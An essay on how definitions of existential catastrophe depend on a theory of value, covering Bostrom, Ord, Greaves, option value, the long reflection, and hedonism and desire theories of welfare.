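# The Value at Stake in Existential Risk: Whatever Humans Care About, or a Theory of Welfare

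## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and where value enters the definition

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in the early 2000s, and philosophers and risk analysts now apply it to the worst outcomes they can foresee from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. These outcomes differ from other disasters because most of the value lost would be in the future.

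Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates how much human life would be lost if humanity lost its future. He assumes that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. This count alone doesn't measure the loss, because the lives could be wonderful or wretched, and a future with fewer people might contain more of something else that matters, such as justice or knowledge. To say how much an event would destroy, one has to say what would have made the future worth having. Writers who define existential catastrophe have mostly postponed that step by using words such as "potential", "desirable" or "value".

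### Three definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The only word there that might be evaluative is "potential", but the rest of the paper uses many evaluative terms. In a "shriek", humanity's successors build an advanced civilisation that achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually changes until the things we value have almost disappeared. Bostrom also allowed an exception for sudden extinction, based on a Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off never existing. If Silenus is right, Bostrom wrote, a collective decision to die out would not count as an existential disaster.

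Bostrom's 2013 paper in *Global Policy* restates the definition and makes its evaluative element explicit. An existential risk is now one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". The paper also drops the proviso about Silenus. Premature extinction always counts, even if some theories of value would rate it as fairly benign. So does permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what its technology could do. A value judgement is needed to identify what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, in which humanity fully develops its technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had.

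*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a replacement definition, under which an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...".

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) returns to the older term "potential", defining existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia. As a post for the research group Convergence Analysis points out, Ord also counts the effects of human action on other animals, and uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. His definition still depends on a judgment of value, because the dystopia he has in mind is a world with its civilisation intact but "with little or no value".

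### Two regimes and an average

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use two imaginary regimes to reach their definition. In the first, a totalitarian government takes control of the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano causes agriculture to fail for decades and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to count the takeover as the catastrophe, whereas a definition limited to extinction would count the eruption. The worst of the damage was done at the takeover, because once the regime was secure, something was eventually going to wipe out humanity.

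They like the extinction test for its simplicity and recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do, but the test is too narrow. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of possible definitions, gives further cases that the test misses: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, or climate change that doesn't hasten extinction but permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support.

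Bostrom's definition correctly counts the first regime as an existential catastrophe, since the takeover permanently destroys humanity's potential for desirable development. The second regime differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of escaping some day. If we say that this takeover has not permanently destroyed humanity's potential, the definition leaves out a disaster that we have the same reasons to prevent as any existential catastrophe. If we say that it has, and humanity does escape, a "permanent" loss has turned out to be temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the problem is that "potential isn't binary". The regime greatly reduces humanity's prospects without eliminating them, and a definition needs some way to express the size of the reduction.

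Expected value provides one. It is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take some invented numbers. Let early extinction be worth 0 and a long, flourishing future be worth 100. Suppose that before the takeover humanity has an 80% chance of the flourishing future and a 20% chance of early extinction. The expected value of the future is then

0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80.

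No possible outcome is worth 80; the figure describes the prospect, with its odds. Now the regime takes over. Let a permanent regime be worth 0 as well, and let the chance of escaping to the flourishing future be 1%, the figure Greaves uses in a similar example:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

The takeover has destroyed 79 of the 80 units of expected value, or nearly 99%. It is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, because the loss depends on the odds at the time. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value drops from 1 to 0. That loss is tiny on the original scale, but it is all the value that remained, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord count it as a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes, expected value rises from 1 to 100. They call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

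The calculation depends on probabilities as well as values, and philosophers disagree about both. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, while Greaves leans towards those that the available evidence supports. Her test case is a dictatorship that new technology has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes it will end until they find out. Greaves wants to count the takeover, rather than the discovery, as the catastrophe. She gets that result by asking what an event would itself cause and setting aside what people would learn from it. The discovery then doesn't count, because finding out that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it any more secure.

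Even if people agreed on the probabilities, they could still disagree about the values. The example assigned a permanent regime a value of 0, but the definition doesn't require this. If someone values the regime at 70, perhaps because it keeps its subjects healthy and content, and the odds of escape stay the same, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3. The takeover then destroys about 12% of the expected value rather than 99%. Greaves suggests 90% as a threshold for "a large fraction" and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. On either threshold, the takeover is no longer an existential catastrophe, solely because the regime was valued differently.

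### Whether "potential" avoids the problem

Ord leaves open whether his formula needs a theory of the good. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he describes "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, and he also leaves the threshold for destroying it vague. Potential sounds like a fact about what humanity could do, and a fact of that kind needs no theory of the good.

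An existential catastrophe cannot be defined only as a loss of possible futures. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari observes that possible futures also include genocide, war and mass suffering. If losing possible futures were bad in itself, extinction would be bad partly because it rules out the genocides. Maheshwari thinks this is easily fixed by counting only the good futures, however one understands "good". That solves the problem, but it makes the definition depend on a judgment about which futures are good.

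Greaves considers ways to make "potential" precise. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. In the example above, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so the regime with its 1% escape route would have destroyed no potential. Perhaps no event ever makes a future strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. Or "potential" might mean how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best course open to it. But people fear a permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to follow anything like the best course under one, so a definition that assumes it will leaves out the scenarios the concept is meant to cover.

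The remaining option is to weight the value of every possible future by its probability, which is expected value again. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value, and prefers to use "expected value", the plainer term, in the official definition.

Greaves grants that the argument is not watertight, and she discusses a case where appealing to expected value alone gives a strange result. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number of people from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. Expected value might fall by as much as in an extinction, yet humanity's prospects from 2200 on are unchanged. Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires a permanent loss of expected value. With "permanent" added,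 the two formulas seem to agree on every case anyone actually worries about, and both need an account of value.

### What "value" stands for

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and add that "desirable future development" played the same role in Bostrom's definition. Both definitions leave readers to decide what counts as valuable or desirable.

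The gloss combines three questions that philosophers usually separate: what is good for an individual, what makes one outcome better than another, and what people in fact want. An example from Bostrom shows the difference. In it, an event reduces biodiversity but has no other significant consequences, either for humans or for any other creature that matters morally.

An individual's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Theories of welfare differ over whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Bostrom stipulates that nobody's life goes any worse in his example.

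Whether the outcome is still worse is a question for axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than which. Somebody who thinks biodiversity is valuable for its own sake will say that it is, even though it is worse for no one. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, takes a similar view of human history. He sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project whose shape over time matters beyond the total or average quality of the lives in it. Other axiologies stay closer to welfare. Totalism adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and it follows quite naturally, as Greaves notes, that premature extinction is enormously bad. It is much less clear that this follows from a "person-affecting" view, roughly the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A theory of welfare therefore doesn't settle by itself whether extinction is a catastrophe,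 since two people could agree completely about what makes a life go well and still disagree about that.

A survey could establish whether people want the threatened species to survive, but not whether the world would be worse if the species died out. Desire theory is a claim about what makes a person's life go well, so someone can reject it while accepting every finding about what people desire. Bostrom writes that a function representing an agent's preferences may be the right standard for advising that agent, but he uses an "ethically warranted" assignment of value to set society's priorities. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, humanity would face one more existential risk, that of choosing a future that looks best but is dismally flawed. Ord's "desired dystopias" also result from such mistakes. In one,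 people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

This makes the comparison with Bostrom less exact than Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest. Read literally, their gloss refers to what we want, while Bostrom's "desirable" refers to what is worth wanting, and the two could differ in the case of the genie's offer. Their gloss can be read less literally, since people can be mistaken about which future contains what they care about, and "care about" may refer to something deeper than any wish they would make today. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not explain how deep, or who "we" are.

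According to the essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory or values, or on the correct ones. This raises the question of whether the definition can keep the phrase "whatever it is we care about" or needs a theory in its place. Such a theory would have to explain what makes a life go well and how the value of a whole future depends on the lives in it and on anything else that matters.

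## The case for leaving the value unspecified

Bostrom accepts that identifying an existential risk requires some standard of value, but he declines to say which theory of value is right. A risk is a prospect that somebody judges to be bad, so what counts as a risk depends on that judgement. He uses an ethical standard rather than the preferences of any particular agent, but moral philosophers disagree about which ethical evaluations are correct, and he will not "attempt to adjudicate any foundational axiological disagreement".

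He does need a theory to calculate how much is at stake. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. On those assumptions, and with his lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives. He says that one could relax the assumptions. A large part of the definition's appeal is that someone who rejects them, and so rejects the estimate, can still accept the definition.

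The word "value" in such a definition works like a variable in algebra, which readers fill in for themselves. Ord's "potential" can be read the same way, with its meaning depending on which moral theories a reader finds credible. His definition leaves open whether it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity stayed on Earth forever, or if the future belonged to digital minds that seemed strange to us but were in some sense happy.

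Leaving the value unspecified lets people who disagree about ultimate ends share a vocabulary and much practical work, since they can try to stop an engineered pandemic without agreeing on what makes survival valuable. They can also keep arguing about the ends, and some of them will change their minds. The drawback is that two people may both call a regime an existential catastrophe and mean different things by it.

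Bostrom doesn't think this makes the concept unusable. He compares it to "democracy" and "efficient labor market", which are also partly evaluative. Anyone can see that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, though harder cases require taking a position on some question of value. Existential catastrophe also has easy cases. He expects general agreement that humanity would have failed if a small population scraped out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers went unused.

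### The argument from agreement

Nobody has to choose between theories that all give the same answer. Bostrom reasons as a utilitarian for most of his paper, then asks whether other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks that several moral views support preventing existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would end or drastically curtail Adams's project of humanity, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to those who think that satisfying preferences is what counts. Those who would leave public policy to democratic deliberation should favour prevention if most of the world's people would support it after thinking it over, and Bostrom finds that plausible even if future people get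 no say. People may also have duties to their ancestors to look after what they handed down and pass it on. Many religious believers would deplore the destruction of God's masterpiece, although Bostrom allows that some might welcome an apocalypse that God brought about as a just punishment. Ord makes a similar case in his book. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Ethics of existential risk*, he gives five possible foundations for concern about existential risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of civilisations, and humanity's cosmic significance.

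The agreement is conditional. Rozendal (2019) adds rights theorists, contractarians and virtue ethicists to the list in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, but says only that most theories favour survival *if the future is significantly positive*. Pessimists and optimists can share a moral theory and still disagree about extinction because they expect different futures. Bostrom makes a similar concession, writing that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one could be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one.

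Rozendal also remarks in a footnote that philosophers had to extend many of these theories to cover future generations. The original social contract, for example, was an agreement within a single generation. If philosophers extended a theory because they already believed that future people matter, its support for preventing extinction is weak independent evidence for that belief.

A better reason to expect agreement is Rozendal's point that many things people value for their own sake tend to increase with population. A larger population can create more beauty, find more meaning, know more and enjoy more welfare. Someone who cares about art and someone who cares about happiness could both want a long future with many people in it. But suffering can grow with population too, so this reasoning still depends on the future being good overall.

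Theories that agree an event is bad can still disagree greatly about how bad it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second war eliminates humanity's future.

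If a war killed 99% of today's 8 billion people and the survivors fully recovered, someone who counts only people already alive would say it did 99% as much damage as a war that killed everyone. Someone who also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would say it did less than 0.0001% as much. Both would think either war terrible. But if an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, the first person should call the 99% war an existential catastrophe and the second should not. Bostrom acknowledges that theories may differ substantially on how bad such a catastrophe is and how much priority it deserves. He cites James Lenman, who holds that it largely doesn't matter when humankind goes extinct, as long as it doesn't happen too soon.

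People don't even agree on whether some futures in which humanity survives would be good or bad. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation includes a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering, might deny that anything is missing. Bostrom also suggests that if helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a technologically mature civilisation that never helped them could count as a flawed realisation. Many people would call the same civilisation a triumph. The argument from agreement therefore works best for extinction, where Bostrom's definition needs no value judgement anyway. It works worst for the futures that led him to include "desirable" in the definition.

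### The argument from ignorance

Bostrom's second argument starts from the possibility that our best theories are wrong. People have often been confident about moral views that their descendants found appalling. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill gives Aristotle as an example. MacAskill describes him as brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet Aristotle thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as deep.

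Bostrom wants to treat uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts. An empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion inside. The same reasoning applies to his example of lost biodiversity, since we don't know whether biodiversity has value for its own sake. If we are sure that losing it wouldn't be good, but unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to prevent the loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that biodiversity has such value, and that losing it would then destroy 50 units of value. The expected loss is 0.10 × 50 = 5 units, even though losing it is probably harmless. Bostrom concludes that a situation can be an existential risk when we reasonably judge that what is coming *might* be existentially bad, even if it is not in fact bad.

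The example depends on Bostrom's stipulation that the loss is certainly not good, and few disputes about the far future are so one-sided. If there were also a 10% chance that the same event would be a gain of 50 units, the expected loss would be zero. Radical changes to human nature could likewise turn out to be good or bad. Bostrom thinks that some could be very desirable, and that permanently ruling them out might itself be an existential catastrophe. Caution about values is then a reason against both making and forbidding such changes, so someone has to weigh the theories on each side.

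The example of the reliable genie gives a more direct reason to leave "value" open. Suppose humanity wishes for whatever its favourite theory of value recommends, and the genie grants the wish. If the definition of existential catastrophe named that theory, the result would be a success by definition, however dismal it was. If the definition leaves "value" open, we can say that humanity carried out its plan perfectly and lost most of what its future could have been worth. People who prefer to name a theory can fairly reply that they too can admit their theory may be false, and can revise their definition when they find a better one.

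Ord agrees with Bostrom about leaving the theory open, but he wouldn't count every such mistake as an existential catastrophe. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that humanity might follow a bad path for millions of years even though it could have turned back at any time. He calls this a "failure to achieve our potential", because there was never a moment at which the potential was lost. A locked-in dystopia does count as an existential catastrophe, because the potential is lost at the moment of lock-in. By that standard, a foolish wish granted by the genie would be an existential catastrophe only if it couldn't be undone. Wiblin thought it almost as likely that humanity would survive and then do something "incredibly lame" as that it would suffer a catastrophe. Ord replied that later generations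 can deal with that danger, while only people alive now can secure the future for them.

### What survivors could find out

Uncertainty about value is a reason to survive if later generations might know better. Bostrom argues that we may be deeply confused about what would make the future good, and that people with more knowledge and sounder judgement could find out. They can do so only if humanity survives and keeps its ability to recognise value and change course. An existential catastrophe would permanently remove that chance, whereas a surviving civilisation could still choose to end itself. Bostrom would even like humanity to acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", for the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured a quick end. So we should preserve the chance to find out what is good, and it seems we can know this without already knowing the answer.

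What one gains from being able to decide later, with better information, is called option value. Its size is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose humanity has two possible plans for its long-term future, and two theories of value seem equally likely to be true. The first theory gives plan A a value of 100 and plan B a value of 20, and the second theory gives the reverse. Extinction is worth 0 on both, and the numbers are on a common scale. If humanity has to commit itself today, either plan has an expected value of

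0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

If it can wait until somebody discovers which theory is true, and then acts on the discovery, it gets 100. Let *p* be the probability that later generations manage both, and suppose that if they fail they do no worse than we would. Survival is then worth

60 + 40*p*.

The second term is the option value, the amount that future learning adds to the expected value of acting on our best guess today. A calculation that left it out would understate what extinction destroys.

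Ord's definition is about humanity in particular because of this capacity to learn and respond. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that humans alone, as far as anyone knows, can respond to "moral reasons and moral argument". If humanity fails, nobody may be left to make the world better or more just. Some ethicists wonder whether it might be possible to create infinite value, and whether that should take priority over preventing existential catastrophe. Applying his reasoning to this extreme case, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity will have a much better chance of creating infinite value, if that is possible at all, once it has survived the present period.

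### Whether anyone would use the option

The formula 60 + 40*p* assumes that people who fail to discover what is good, or who discover it and ignore it, do no worse than we would. The main objection to the option-value argument is that they might do far worse.

Rozendal presses this point in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from the thesis. An option is usually most valuable when we are very uncertain whether we will want something and could never get it back if we lost it. Rozendal grants that human civilisation roughly meets both conditions, but adds that somebody must also be able to make the choice later, with better information. Future people may lack the ability to change humanity's course, or the motivation to do so if the future looks bad, and the option has value only if they have both. But people wise, powerful and coordinated enough to abandon a bad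 future probably wouldn't be heading for one.

Rozendal credits the point to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), which illustrates it with made-up numbers. The paper considers a narrow option, the ability to decide later not to settle space. It imagines that we are undecided between two moral views. One prioritizes avoiding suffering and other bad things, and the other, a balanced view, also values creating good things. We also don't know who will control the future. It could be indifferent agents, who care about nothing we would value, or good agents, who have exactly the values we would reach after ideal reflection. The paper treats all four combinations as equally likely and assigns each one a value for settling space.

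| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on avoiding bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average of the four cases is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. With it, good agents who learn that the first view is correct refrain from settling space, and the −10 becomes 0. The average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. The −100 remains because indifferent agents have no interest in holding back. The option would be worth 5 if we were certain that good agents would be in charge, and nothing if we were certain that indifferent agents would be.

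Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ran a model in which there is a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units. It put the option value at 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the power to cancel every bad future and keep every good one would be worth about 0.22. Neither number measures anything real, but both calculations illustrate that the option helps least in the futures where it is most needed. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, makes this complaint on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. He objects that a plan to prevent extinction and leave moral philosophy to posterity would serve their values only if careful, compassionate people were already in control.

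Defenders of the option-value argument can point out that this test is narrow. The critics mostly ask whether future people would call off a bad future. Bostrom is at least as interested in whether they would find a better use for a good one, which the choice between plans A and B illustrates. This kind of option has value in exactly the futures where people are wise and able to act. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this wider kind of option value and say they have already counted it elsewhere in their estimate. They conclude that preventing extinction has positive expected value on most of the moral views they consider, even though the narrow option contributes little.

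Bostrom's argument also covers every existential catastrophe, whereas Rozendal's excerpt deals only with extinction. A future in the hands of powerful fools who can never recover from their mistakes would be a flawed realisation, and Bostrom wants to prevent that too. This answers the objection, but if the advice is to prevent whatever would destroy most of the future's value, it is hard to dispute and gives no guidance on how to divide effort between keeping humanity alive and improving what it does. Rozendal makes a similar remark about Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, on which whether to prevent existential catastrophe "becomes a non-question", although whether to prevent extinction is still a real question.

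How much the option is worth therefore depends on why people are unsure about the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is a lot of option value if people trust their descendants but don't know which moral theory those descendants will find to be correct, and none if people mainly fear that their descendants won't care about morality. Gloor also concedes that even careful reflection would leave some bad outcomes to prevent, and that later generations may learn things about the world that change which outcomes look worst. He thinks option value raises the priority of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly.

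### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have a proposal for making *p* larger. Ord divides humanity's strategy into three phases. Humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there, which he calls existential security. Then it should work out the best use of its future, and only then carry out the plan. *The Precipice*, as quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, calls the second phase the Long Reflection, in which humanity would "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes the same period in the research agenda that MichaelA quotes, but gives the task as working out "what is ultimately of value". These could be different tasks, and people could work out what they desire without having started to work out what is of value.

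The forum entry *Long reflection* lists widely varying estimates of how long the reflection should take: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. MacAskill pictures ten billion people debating moral questions for 10,000 years, which would still be a tiny part of a future that could last for billions. In the meantime they would avoid irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. He would like AI to help them, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it.

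The proposal doesn't fully answer the objection, because it describes a world in which people are already secure, patient and open to argument, while the objection is about worlds in which they aren't. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a later forum post, quotes Anthony DiGiovanni on one way to end up in such a world. If people start settling space before they have reflected together, the distances between the new civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral goal. The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes in advance, and explicitly does not recommend raising the risk of extinction.

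Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin, asked whether the long reflection would turn into ordinary tribal politics. Ord agreed that current political debate falls far short of what the reflection would need, a consensus that one could expect people to share in a thousand years. He also accepted that there might be no correct moral theory to find, only different preferences, and that people might then never agree. In that case, the aim would be the best available compromise. MacAskill describes one in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss. Such a settlement might be perfectly good, but the reflection would have failed to replace the variable "value" with a single answer.

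One commenter on the forum post says that the argument works best for a person whose own options stay open, and that humanity as a whole might make the opposite choices from that person's. Even after careful reflection, people might endorse harsh retribution, or accept a risk of enormous suffering for a chance of enormous benefits. The commenter also imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

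Bostrom tries to exclude such cases when he describes the state humanity should aim for. He wants future people to have greater knowledge, sounder judgement, more technology and resources, and a better ability to solve global coordination problems. He also wants humanity to reach that state with its values uncorrupted, and if possible improved. One could measure much of the rest without settling any moral question, but to tell whether people's values have improved or been corrupted, one needs at least a rough idea of what is good.

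## The case for naming a theory of welfare

We may be able to tell a thriving civilisation from a ruined one with only a rough idea of what is good, but we need a more precise idea to compare two kinds of ruin. Suppose extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support by three-quarters, while those who remain live as well as anyone would have otherwise. Or suppose a world government keeps the population at full size but drugs everybody into lasting contentment, so that nobody ever learns or makes anything new again. Someone who can prevent only one of these needs to know which is worse. If contentment is all that makes a life go well, the emptier world has lost far more than the drugged one. If knowledge and achievement matter most, the drugged world has probably lost more. People who leave "value" undefined cannot rank the two, because they can't measure "most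 of the value" until they say what to count.

Greaves writes the test for an existential catastrophe as an inequality. In words, an event passes if

(expected value now − expected value given the event) > α × (expected value now − expected value given immediate, painless extinction),

where α is the threshold, say 0.9. Dividing the first fall by the second gives the fraction of expected value lost. To calculate either fall, one needs a value function, a rule that gives every possible future a number. Extinction is a special case. If the event is itself immediate, painless extinction, the two falls are the same and the fraction is 1, whatever the value function, so long as the future was worth having. For an event that leaves survivors, the fraction could be almost anything, and nobody can find it without knowing how much the survivors' future is worth.

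Greaves mostly takes the value at stake to be welfare. She describes the standard cases of existential catastrophe with survivors as ones in which the future population becomes so much smaller or worse off that total welfare falls massively. She says this is "generally" so, because a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also count as an existential catastrophe. But we can't say how large a fall in total welfare is until we specify what welfare is.

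*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory. Most philosophers still use this division.

### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering, and that anything else matters to a person's welfare only through its effects on those two. "Pleasure" here covers much more than bodily enjoyment. Parfit counts quenching a strong thirst, but also solving an intellectual puzzle, listening to music, and knowing that one's child is happy.

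Pleasant experiences have no particular feeling in common. Parfit thinks they are united by people wanting them while they are having them, and he calls this view preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric but confused. Euphoria is more pleasant, but a preference-hedonist can say that Freud chose the better state of mind. So even a hedonist has to say which kind of hedonism they accept before they can judge a future full of euphoric people.

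Hedonism is attractive because it seems hard to benefit somebody who never feels the difference. In *Introduction to the Philosophy of Well-Being*, Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden (2020) observe that agony is bad, in the first instance, because of how it feels, and ask how something could have affected a person who never felt its impact.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gave the best-known argument against the view that only experiences matter. He imagines a machine that stimulates your brain through electrodes so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you don't know you are in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only experiences matter, you should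 plug in for life.

Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug into a machine that gave us any experience we wanted while we floated in a tank, for three reasons. We want to actually write a novel, and feeling as if we had written one isn't enough. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for years isn't brave or kind or witty. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagines further machines to supply whatever the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make you brave and kind, but surely, he says, nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. Nozick finds it disturbing that these machines live our lives for us, and suggests that we want to live them ourselves.

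Surveys can measure how many people would refuse the experience machine, but Nozick's conclusion is about what matters, not only what people choose. When he restated the argument in 1989, he described a man who is happy because he is deceived. Critics pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs, and his apparently loving children detest him. Few of us would call this a wonderful life, even though he never finds out. Nozick says that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

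Hedonists can try to make the experience machine more attractive by letting its users make real choices and share one virtual world. Nozick considered a version in which everyone floats in the same tank and sees the same illusion, and he found it less objectionable, but still objectionable. Roger Crisp gives a better reply in *Well-Being*, his survey of the field for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game. People who believe that reading and playing are worthwhile in themselves will probably enjoy their lives more. A hedonist should therefore expect happy people to recoil from the machine, and can say that their reaction is useful but not a guide to the truth. This reply weakens the argument against hedonism but gives no independent reason to be a hedonist. Crisp thinks philosophers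 dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the machine.

According to hedonism, a good future needs only a great deal of pleasure and very little suffering. When Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, he told them to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. But everyone plugging in is the case that matters when judging the whole future, and a hedonist who accepts the machine for one person has no obvious reason to object to it for everyone.

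Hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure, does not require the pleasure to be human. The encyclopedia describes a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by its intensity and duration. Suppose the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 1. The human life totals 80,000 units, and the oyster's exceeds that after 80,000 years. By the same arithmetic, replacing humanity with oysters that lived long enough would be an improvement. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by arguing that some pleasures are more valuable by nature, so that no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His critics answered that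 if nobility makes one pleasure better than another, then something besides pleasantness is valuable, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

### Desire theory

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, with stronger desires counting for more. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is fulfilled, in the standard sense, if the thing desired actually happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. The theory therefore avoids the experience machine objection, since someone who wants to write a great novel but spends their life in the machine hasn't written one.

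The main argument for the desire theory starts from an idea that Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton. Whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we could benefit a woman by giving her things that do not appeal to her and never will. Desiring something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive, so it is natural to think that welfare depends on desire. Economists had a more practical reason for adopting the theory. Pleasure is hard to measure, but people's choices reveal what they prefer.

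Not every desire can count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that is thought to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, they never meet again, and the stranger does recover without Parfit's ever hearing of it. It isn't plausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers a restricted version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. (Most of what people care about isn't about their own lives, so this already separates desire theory from "whatever it is we care about".)

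The restriction has an odd consequence for people who are already dead. Parfit imagines himself as an exile who can never get news of his children. On the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad *for him*. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, because he failed at something he strongly wanted to do. This is true even if their lives go wrong only after his death. A Success Theorist would presumably say that human extinction does no harm to a dead person who merely wished humanity well, but might harm one who spent decades building something meant to last.

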